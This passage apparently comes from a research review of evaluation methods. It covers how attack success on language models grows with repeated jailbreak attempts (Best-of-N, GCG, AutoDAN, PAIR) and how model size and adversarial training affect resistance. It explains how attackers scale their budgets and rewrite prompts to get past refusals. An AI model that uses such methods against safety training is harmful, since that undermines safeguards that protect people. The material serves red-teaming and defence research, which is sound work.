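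Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the usual single-try score is *c*/6. A stricter score, written pass^4, is the probability that four answers drawn from the six are all right:

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, on pass^4. The family score is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores, which is the probability that all 16 answers are right.

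The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over all questions, it would have had only a 70% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors fell mostly on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Repetition alone, without any change of wording, therefore explains much of the fall.

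The test also overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes. With one attempt and no tools, they got 91% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had already removed those that people most often got wrong. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

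### When the right answer changes

A mutation can change a question's correct answer. Suppose a library opens at nine and stays open for eight hours, and the question is when it closes. If a typo turns "eight" into "eighty", the answer is no longer five o'clock, and a model that still answers five has misread the question. An evaluator who reused the original answer would mark that response correct and penalize a model that read the question more carefully.

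The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* have their own answer keys, so this error doesn't arise. But a variant can be harder than its original. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions had only 11 wrong answers combined. That variant is probably harder, not just worded differently. Models also ignore changes that matter. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the altered detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

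Longer rewrites are less likely to keep the task the same. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that models made up more facts when a fuzzer mutated the text and images. The fuzzed prompts were on average about 17 times as long as the originals, with added distractions and false appeals to authority. A model that fails on such a prompt may have been misled by the added material.

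Romanou and colleagues checked their mutations on 100 sampled cases for each pair of benchmark and mutation. A model judged whether the expected answer stayed the same and whether the question still had the information needed to answer it, and experts labelled some of the riskier cases. The mutations kept all crucial information in 99.8% of judged cases, so changes in what the questions ask can explain very little of the performance loss in that study.

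#### Filtering out false failures

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how much such a check can matter. Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need an answer key. For example, a classifier should give two texts the same label if they mean the same thing. Chen and Besenk trained small models (66 million to about 500 million parameters) to classify film reviews, news stories and software issues.

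They began with texts that a model had classified correctly, and found the most influential word by hiding each word in turn and watching how the prediction changed. A larger language model, gpt-oss-20b, then weakened or removed that word, or inserted a misleading one. For comparison, a simple program deleted the word outright. Every mutant then had to pass two automatic checks:

- **Meaning.** A model estimated whether the original text implied the mutant and whether the mutant implied the original. The lower of the two probabilities had to exceed 0.08. Both directions are necessary because "the library is open until five on Sunday" implies "the library is open on Sunday", but the shorter sentence has lost the closing time.
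- **Fluency.** The mutation could not raise the text's perplexity by more than about 35%.

The table shows the published success rates, averaged over the three tasks and four models. A success is a mutant that changes the label the model assigns. The last column gives the share of sampled mutants that people judged to be fluent and to have the same label as the original.

| Mutation | Success before checks | Success after checks | Valid according to people |
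|---|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes the word | 7.1% | 4.6% | 74% |
| Language model inserts a misleading word | 9.4% | 2.8% | 41% |
| Program deletes the word | 7.4% | 1.7% | 19% |

The two kinds of model-written mutation had an average success rate of 3.70% after the checks, less than half their rate before. Inserting misleading words had looked the most effective before the checks, but no longer did afterwards. The largest correction was for deletions in film reviews, where the success rate against one model fell from 17.57% to 1.71%.

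The filtered rates are not exact either. People judged that 95% of the mutants the meaning check accepted had kept their label, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected, so the check also threw out genuine failures. Its threshold of 0.08 is also very low, so it can accept mutants that change the meaning. One of the paper's own examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its scores would pass both checks, although a model that relabels that review as negative has arguably made no mistake.

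### Is the fault in the model or the scoring?

Even when the question stays the same, a scoring program can make a model appear sensitive to prompt changes. A program that looks for "5 pm" will reject "five o'clock". Some multiple-choice tests count the listed option the model rates most probable as its answer instead of checking a written reply, even if the model would have written something else.

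Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods produce much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became much more stable. For mathematics, a carefully written scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the model judge's.

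These results cast doubt on some of the 2023 figures. The formatting study scored LLaMA-2-70B by comparing probabilities and GPT-3.5 by requiring an exact match with the start of the reply.

Individual answers can change even when average accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were right under every template or wrong under every template. The other 14% switched between right and wrong, though average accuracy barely moved. The share that switched was 27% over all six benchmarks and 48% on a set of difficult science questions. The models always output their most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes, though marking errors might account for a few. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability, which they are for a benchmark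 average, but they are less reassuring for someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

The two sides also tested different kinds of mutation. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, while the largest losses for commercial models in *Brittlebench* came from damage to words. Both found that paraphrasing did little harm to most models. Earlier studies cited in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found larger effects, with paraphrased instructions reversing model rankings and small typos significantly lowering accuracy. Better scoring seems to remove much of the sensitivity to format, but probably not the effect of typos.

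When a model is the judge, its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure this dependence instead of assuming that switching to a model judge has no drawbacks. The problem is likely to be smaller here than in judging harmful responses, because the judge is given the correct answer.

### Why accuracy and refusals can diverge

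A model can be robust on ordinary tasks and still be easy to jailbreak. If Wei and colleagues' hypothesis of mismatched generalization is right, a model that gets better at reading scrambled text could even become easier to jailbreak, unless its safety training also covers such text.

Refusing too often lowers accuracy as well as attack success. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the harmless questions in *Humanity's First Exam* 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

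Occasional failures also affect accuracy and ASR@N differently. Accuracy averages over attempts, so a 2% failure rate looks excellent, but the same rate of failed refusals could produce a high ASR@N. The closest counterpart in accuracy testing is a score like the family score, which a single wrong answer can spoil. Even with matching measures, a fair comparison would have to apply the same mutations to harmless and harmful requests on the same models. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, tested only ordinary tasks.

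## How does success grow with repeated attempts?

More attempts succeed on more requests, but with diminishing returns. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, random text changes succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. A run of 100 attempts per request cost about $9 on GPT-4o, and a run of 10,000 cost $866, so researchers try to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Several formulas do this fairly well over a tenfold range, but their predictions differ beyond that, where the success curve could bend gradually or turn sharply towards 100%.

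### From one goal to many

Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other attempts. All *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. This calculation suits Best-of-N, but not PAIR or hill climbing, which use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones.

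ASR@N for a set of goals is the average of this formula over those goals. The table compares two invented sets with almost the same success rate on a single attempt.

| Attempts | Every goal has *p* = 0.01 | Half have *p* = 0.02, half have *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

In the second set, 100 attempts break 87% of the easier goals and only 1% of the harder ones. The next 900 attempts break the remaining easier goals but fewer than a tenth of the harder ones. An attacker always progresses more slowly when *p* varies between goals than when every goal has the same average *p*. To predict ASR@N, an evaluator therefore needs to know how *p* varies between goals, especially how many goals have a very small *p*.

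### The Best-of-N power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted its results with a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of goals still unbroken, so the formula means that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by roughly the same factor. On a log-log plot, −log(ASR) against the number of attempts is a straight line with slope −*b*. The slope was similar for many of the models, while *a* varied a lot, so the models differed more in how many goals broke early than in how quickly further attempts helped.

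The published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate the formula. The attack success rate (ASR) was 41.2% at 100 attempts, where −log(ASR) is 0.887, and 62.7% at 1,000 attempts, where it is 0.467. The tenfold increase in attempts multiplied −log(ASR) by 0.53, so *b* is about 0.28. Another tenfold increase should reduce −log(ASR) to 0.246, for a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate at 10,000 attempts was 78.0%. The same calculation for Gemini 1.5 Pro gives 50.8%, and the measured rate was 49.7%.

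A real forecast is harder than this, because the published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts are averages over reshuffled results that probably come from the full run. To test this properly, the researchers fitted the law to only the first 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts for text at 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. At 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The overall average error was 4.6 points.

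The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. One cause was that the reshuffling procedure gave requests that had survived all 1,000 attempts no chance of ever breaking. When the researchers gave each of these requests a small random chance instead, the error for text fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the same change made the forecasts for images too high, by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A forecast can thus depend heavily on assumptions about the requests that have not yet broken, and a short run provides little information about them.

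### Why exponentials average into a power law

The power law needs explaining because the chance that all *N* attempts at a single goal fail, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline for each individual goal or problem, both in the Best-of-N data and in records of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems many times. The power law appeared only in the average, and they traced it to a small share of goals with extremely low *p*.

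This can happen, for example, if half of the goals have *p* = 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on without end.

| Attempts | Share of goals still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks nearly all of one group of goals and leaves the harder groups, so the share of unbroken goals halves each time. This share follows a power law with *b* = 0.30, even though each goal's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

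The general argument is similar. After *N* attempts, most goals with *p* well above 1/*N* have broken and most goals with *p* well below 1/*N* have not. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of goals with *p* below 1/*N*. Suppose that the density of goals near *p* = 0 has the form *Cp*^(*b*−1), where *C* is a constant. Adding it up from 0 to 1/*N* gives

unbroken share ≈ (*C*/*b*) × *N*^(−*b*)

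The exact calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues gives the same *N*^(−*b*) with a slightly different constant. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the density of goals near zero has this form.

This account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request to this model succeeded within the budget of attempts, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise in the average. The exception may depend on how the responses were graded, though. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that success on Llama 3 seemed to level off at large budgets, and attributes this to human reviewers rejecting responses that the automatic judge had flagged.

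It is less clear why the distribution so often has the right form. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include goals that vary widely in difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that follow a neat law. If so, the exponent *b* depends on the choice of goals as well as on the model, and could differ between benchmarks.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

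Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that *p* varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to *p*^(*α*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β*−1). Near zero, the density behaves like *p*^(*α*−1), which produces a power law with exponent *α*. A small *α* means that many goals are very hard.

To find the unbroken share after *N* attempts, they average (1 − *p*)ᴺ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)ᴺ only replaces *β* with *β* + *N*, so the average has an exact formula:

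1 − ASR@N = Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large *N*, the ratio Γ(*β* + *N*) / Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*) is close to *N*^(−*α*), which leaves

1 − ASR@N ≈ *cN*^(−*α*), where *c* = Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)

The same formula holds for a smaller budget *n* that the evaluator has already tested. Dividing one version by the other removes *c*:

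ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of goals within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken goals by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50. That share falls from 60% to 30%, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 70%. The prediction would be 62% with *α* = 0.2 and 76% with *α* = 0.4.

The evaluator estimates *α* by finding the Beta distribution that makes the observed success counts across goals most likely. If a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, its *p* could be zero, but it could also be 0.005. The baseline that Feng and colleagues compared with their method treats the observed share of successes as the true *p*, so if the first 100 attempts at a goal all fail, it predicts that every later attempt will fail too.

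They tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two judges, and used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Across the twelve combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate under one judge was 92.6%. The method predicted 89.4% and the baseline predicted 77.2%. In six of the twelve combinations the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for a forecast to be too high, and the largest error was 6 points. With only 40 of the 159 goals, the average error rose to 2.9 points.

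The exponent also explains why random text changes overtook ADV-LLM, an attack that adds text written by a trained model to the request, within 15 attempts. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of goals ADV-LLM had not broken fell from 33% to 25%, an *α* of about 0.18. For random text changes, the share fell from 17% to 7%, an *α* of about 0.51. ADV-LLM was better at the easier goals but left more goals that it had almost no chance of breaking.

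Rearranging the formula gives the budget needed to reach a target:

*N* = *n* × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/*α*)

In the worked example, reaching 95% would take about 400,000 attempts with *α* = 0.3 but about 50,000 with *α* = 0.4. Small errors in *α* therefore matter much more for distant targets than for near ones. The tests of this version had near targets. Starting from 200 attempts, the method predicted budgets of 197, 382 and 466 attempts, while the true budgets were 223, 320 and 484. The paper states at one point that a small *α* means fast growth, but its formula implies the opposite.

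### A turn towards exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can make success grow much faster than a power law. They sampled many replies from Llama and OLMo models, first to plain requests and then to requests with an added string from GCG or AutoDAN. They call this prompt injection, although the added strings are jailbreaks in the sense used here. Plain requests followed a power law. With the added strings, the unbroken share fell as

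1 − ASR@N ≈ *CN*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μN*)

The first part is a power law with exponent *ν*, and the second is an exponential that dominates once *N* is larger than about 1/*μ*. In their explanation, *μ* is approximately the minimum chance that the hardest goal breaks on each attempt. If some goals are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and only the power law remains. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential part is 0.90 after 10 attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000. Up to a few dozen attempts, the curve would be hard to distinguish from a power law.

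Whether the minimum exists depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. A weak attack makes most goals easier but leaves some nearly safe, while a strong one raises the chance of success on every goal. Halder and colleagues' results on two models are consistent with this. Success grew close to a power law on GPT-Turbo 4.5 but clearly departed from one on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. They also built a simplified mathematical model of text generation, based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which replies fall into safe and unsafe clusters. An attack shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters, and both kinds of growth appear as the shift gets stronger.

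### A drifting exponent

In September 2026, Marco Biroli of the University of Chicago challenged both the fixed exponent and this explanation of the exponential turn in *Escaping Alignment*. The paper separates two budgets that other work usually merges, the number of variants *N* and the number of completions *M* that the attacker samples from each variant. In slightly simplified notation, one completion succeeds with probability

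*p* = e^(−*A* − *h*/*T*)

*A* and *h* are "barriers", a term from physics, and a higher barrier means a lower chance of success. *A* belongs to the goal and is the same for all its variants. *h* is a random barrier that differs from one variant to the next, and *T* is the sampling temperature. Five numbers describe a model under a given kind of mutation: the average and spread of *A*, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of *h* for each goal, and the correlation between the two. The success rate with both budgets is then

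ASR@(N, M) = average over goals of 1 − [average over variants of (1 − *p*)^*M*]ᴺ

When *M*, the number of completions per variant, is small, success depends mostly on the total number of completions, so 100 variants with one completion each do about as well as 50 variants with two. Extra completions per variant become less useful as *M* approaches e^*A*, which is about 6 for a typical goal on Qwen2.5 3B. Models differ in how much the variant matters. Gemma 2 9B's resistance came mostly from *A*, so trying a new variant should help little more than repeating an old one, while Llama 3.1 8B's resistance came mostly from *h*.

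The temperature affects only *h*. If *A* is 1 and *h* is 2, the chance of success is 0.7% at temperature 0.5, 5.0% at 1 and 9.7% at 1.5. If the temperature affected both *A* and *h*, the chance would be 0.2% at 0.5 and 13.5% at 1.5. Biroli ran 100 goals on Qwen2.5 3B at five temperatures and used the results at temperature 1 to predict the other four. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a formula in which the temperature affects both *A* and *h*.

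Another experiment tested whether the barrier *h* is a property of the variant. A simple formula applied to the model's internal state after it had read a variant, but before it replied, explained 69% of the variation in success between variants of the same goal. Biroli then adjusted the random changes in the direction that the formula linked to a lower barrier, and success rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. The opposite adjustment lowered it to 2.2%, while random adjustments left it near 6%. Some variants are therefore more likely to succeed than others even before the reply is sampled.

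#### Why the exponent drifts

In this model, the logarithm of a goal's average success rate is roughly normally distributed. This gives fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution would, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster compared with a power law. The table shows the exponent measured on Qwen2.5 7B at different numbers of variants, with one completion each. The last column shows what fraction of the unbroken share would remain after a further tenfold increase in variants if the exponent stayed the same.

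| Variants | Exponent | Share surviving ten times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 32% |
| 300 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

A power law fitted to the first 100 variants would underestimate later success. This matches the forecasts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that were too low and the slightly faster-than-expected growth on GPT-4o. The treatment of unbroken requests could also explain some of the forecast error.

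Biroli fitted the five numbers to results from 100 variants and predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000. On Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.9 for the Beta model and 2.0 for a power law. The five-number model also did better with a stricter judge and in most tests on goals left out of the fit. But the fit used 300 completions for each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 responses per goal, more than the 10,000 it was predicting. Feng and colleagues' method needs only 100 responses per goal, so it is still more practical for a modest forecast.

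The model has been tested fairly narrowly. Biroli tested it on five open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most runs added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which an attacker with black-box access can't do. One check on Qwen2.5 3B used random character changes like those in Best-of-N, and the five numbers reproduced the observed success rates to within 1.7 points on average. Paraphrases and other rewrites by a language model remain untested.

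#### A small benchmark can cause the same turn

Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the limited number of goals in a benchmark. The invented set above had an endless series of harder and harder goals. Suppose an evaluator instead has only eight goals, four with *p* = 0.1, two with 0.01 and two with 0.001. On average, about 9% are still unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but only 0.001% after 10,000, compared with 8% in the endless set. The model is the same in both cases, but the small set has no goals with *p* below 0.001, so once *N* is well above 1,000, the curve follows the exponential of its hardest goals.

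The results on 400 goals with Qwen2.5 3B behaved this way, following the five-number model up to about 110 variants (1 divided by the hardest goal's success rate) and then becoming exponential. When Biroli recalculated the curve with random subsets of the goals, the change came earlier for smaller subsets and later for larger ones. If it were caused by a minimum chance of success that the attack gives every goal, adding goals should not have kept delaying it.

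This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because the attacks were different. Biroli's model assumes the attacker draws every variant independently in the same way, and the paper says it doesn't describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step, such as GCG and AutoDAN. Those attacks produced the exponential turn in Halder and colleagues' study. A GCG string could well give every goal a minimum chance of success above zero, even if random noise doesn't.

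Judge errors could also produce the turn, because false positives set a minimum for a goal's recorded *p*, however well the model refuses. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the completions from Qwen2.5 3B, but only 14% of its flags were correct in a sample that a person labelled without seeing its verdicts. For the 20 hardest goals, the person confirmed only 2 of 97 completions that Granite flagged but a stricter judge did not. The turn at about 110 variants therefore reflects Granite's mistakes more than the model's behaviour. With the stricter judge, the expected turn moved to about 20,000 variants, beyond the 10,000 tested. Halder and colleagues used Mistral 7B as their judge, so their results could contain a similar minimum, especially if the added strings led to odd replies that are hard to grade.

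### The data that would decide

The most direct test would run one attack on sets of, say, 100, 400 and 2,000 goals drawn from the same source. As the set grows, the exponential turn should move to larger budgets if it comes from the size of the benchmark, but settle at one budget if the attack gives every goal a minimum chance of success. The test would need to cover both random mutations and GCG strings on the same models, since each side has so far studied the attack that suits its explanation.

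People would also have to check the flagged responses for the last few goals to break, since those goals determine the end of the curve. The experimenters should record variants and completions separately, because success may not grow by the same law with each. Halder and colleagues appear to have kept each added string fixed and sampled more completions, while Biroli's exponent comes from adding variants. The experimenters should also keep sampling after the first success, since stopping there gives only a rough estimate of each goal's *p*.

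Even this experiment could not show that a goal is unbreakable. The power law, the Beta model and the five-number model all assume that success eventually reaches 100%, while the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to success against computation levels off. When Biroli counted only responses that both judges flagged, 43 of the 400 goals on Qwen2.5 7B had no successes in 10,000 attempts. Such a goal could still have a success rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of breaking it with another 10,000 attempts.

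## Do larger models resist better, and do settings matter?

Larger models do not reliably resist mutated prompts better than smaller ones. They tend to refuse plain harmful requests more often, but they understand disguised requests that confuse smaller models. Training seems to matter more than size. Setting the temperature to 0 gives limited protection against an attacker who can try thousands of variants. Longer reasoning helps more against prompt injection than against harmful requests.

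### Size is hard to isolate

A large model released this year differs from a small one released in 2023 in at least four ways. It has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and does better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It is also newer, so its developer has had time to train it against known attacks, and it may have had more safety training. Developers rarely disclose the amount of safety training, so few studies can hold it constant.

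Comparing models from one family helps isolate the effect of size because they share a design and much of their training, but two models of the same family and size can still behave very differently. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of MiniCPM-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* Both versions were trained on example replies, and one was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The version with the extra training answered 46% of plain harmful requests, compared with 19% for the other. A study that mixed such versions could mistake this effect of training for an effect of size.

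### Correlations that point both ways

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. They used twelve attacks, counting the plain question as one. The rank correlation between size and average attack success rate (ASR) was +0.11, where a positive value means larger models were easier to attack, but this was not statistically significant. The correlation was much higher for two attacks, at +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds an optimised string to an elaborate template. Both attacks wrap the request in long, meaningful text that the model has to follow, and both use the model's token probabilities, which requires more access than many services allow.

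The researchers ran the same attacks on two larger models, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B. The table compares the second with a smaller chat model from its family:

| Attack | StableLM 2, 1.6B | StableLM 2, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 50.3% | 42.6% |
| PAIR | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% |

The larger model refused plain requests far more often but did worse against the two attacks with elaborate templates. Qwen3 14B was also more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive than the smaller Qwen3 models, but less vulnerable to AutoDAN. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks could conclude that larger models resist better or that they resist worse, depending on the attack.

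Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found the opposite correlation, with attacks tending to succeed less often on larger models. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the rank correlation between size and attack success rate (ASR) was −0.64. With only seven models, a correlation that strong could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

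Among their three Llama models, the 3B model had an ASR of 30.8%, and the two 8B models had 17.2% and 18.4%. Almost all of the difference came from prompts that presented the request as hypothetical, which succeeded 82% of the time on the 3B model and 18% and 26% on the 8B models. But these figures count partly harmful answers as successes, and the researchers had not yet validated the model judge that labelled them. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. When only fully harmful answers were counted, the 3B model's ASR was 1.2%, between the 8B models' 0.4% and 1.6%.

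Some studies find that attacks succeed most often against the mid-sized models in a family. In *JailBound* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 12B were each easier to attack than the smaller and larger models in their series. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested prompt injection on Qwen models of several sizes and found that risk did not rise or fall steadily as the models became more useful.

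### Can the model understand the disguise?

One explanation for these mixed results is that a disguised request has to pass two hurdles:

P(success) = P(model understands the request) × P(model answers, if it understands)

Larger models are probably better at understanding mutated prompts, which helps the attacker, but also better at refusing harmful requests. Attack success could therefore peak at a middle model size, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

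| Model | Understands | Answers if it understands | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Large | 98% | 10% | 10% |

The smallest models in Wang and colleagues' study fit this account. MobiLlama 0.5B answered 53% of plain harmful questions but only 2% of those inside human-written jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN never succeeded on it. Caution is unlikely to explain these low rates, since the model answered about half of the plain questions. Translation into low-resource languages also rarely worked on the small models, because they handled those languages poorly.

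To test the explanation, the researchers had another model score how relevant each reply was to the harmful question. The families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant replies, and the relevance of their replies fell the most between plain and disguised requests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack that gets an irrelevant reply can't count as successful.

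A better test is to disguise a question whose answer is known, because a wrong answer then suggests that the model misunderstood the question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) comes close to this by measuring how much accuracy jailbroken models lose on scientific benchmarks. Less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, failed mainly at decoding the disguised question, before they could reason about it.

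Niloy and Rahaman's results for encodings and similar disguises don't fit this pattern. These attacks succeeded 56% to 72% of the time on all seven models, with no clear trend by size. A 3B model may already be able to read most of these disguises, or the lenient judge may have hidden any difference, since it labelled only 7.1% of the responses fully harmful. A model's ability to understand the prompt should matter most for encodings, long templates and rare languages, because a typo or a few random capitals would confuse very few models.

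### A controlled test of size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of how model size affects robustness. Earlier results conflicted. People trying to break models by hand had generally found larger ones harder to break, while attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger ones. The test used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which share a design and training data, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

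Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks, where the right answer is known and success needs no judge. The models decided:

- whether an email was spam
- whether a film review was positive
- which of two replies was more helpful
- which of two replies was more harmless
- whether two passwords matched
- whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second

Howe and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, then counted attacks only on examples the model had classified correctly beforehand. This kept a weak model's ordinary mistakes from looking like a lack of robustness. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests they had refused before the attack.

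All three attacks added text to the end of the input. The simplest appended ten random tokens and drew new ones after each failure, much like a random mutation. BEAST built a string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. GCG, described earlier, used the model's gradients.

Size alone did not consistently protect models. GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's classification of film reviews almost every time, and the largest model's less than 20% of the time. However, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack on the spam task than one about a fiftieth of its size, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

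The exception was harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted GCG better. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger chat models learn more from safety training. Yet the 14B model, the most robust in this test, was the most vulnerable Qwen2.5 model in *JailBound*. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the type of attack may also explain the reversal. GCG strings are usually meaningless, so a larger model's better understanding does little to help the attacker.

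#### Training against attacks

The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, trains it to respond correctly to the attacked examples, and repeats. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

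Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round required more. They also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against GCG strings at the end of an email, the larger models kept most of their robustness when the string was moved to 90% of the way through, but no model resisted reliably when it was moved to the beginning.

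#### The compute needed by each side

To compare attack and defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of spam examples after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

The slope on a log-log plot measures how quickly the computation needed for an attack grows with the computation used for adversarial training. If the slope were 1, a developer who doubled the training computation would force the attacker to double theirs. In the experiments the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up with a doubling by using less than twice as much computation. For example, if the slope were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled the training computation would only force the attacker to double theirs.

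The whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as model size increased. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from results on a single task with models of at most 12 billion parameters.

The developer spends compute on adversarial training once, while the attacker in these tests spent it on every email. In one comparison, an attack using a millionth of the compute from the model's original training succeeded on half of the emails. Adversarial training with ten times the compute of one such attack cut the success rate to under 10%. The defender's position therefore looks better than it does from the slope alone, unless attackers can reuse a string that works.

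### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker who uses a language model to rewrite prompts can also benefit from a better model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured attackers and targets together in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, an expanded version of the study of attacker–target pairs mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, then used them to attack 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, persuasion and Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. They tested each combination on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

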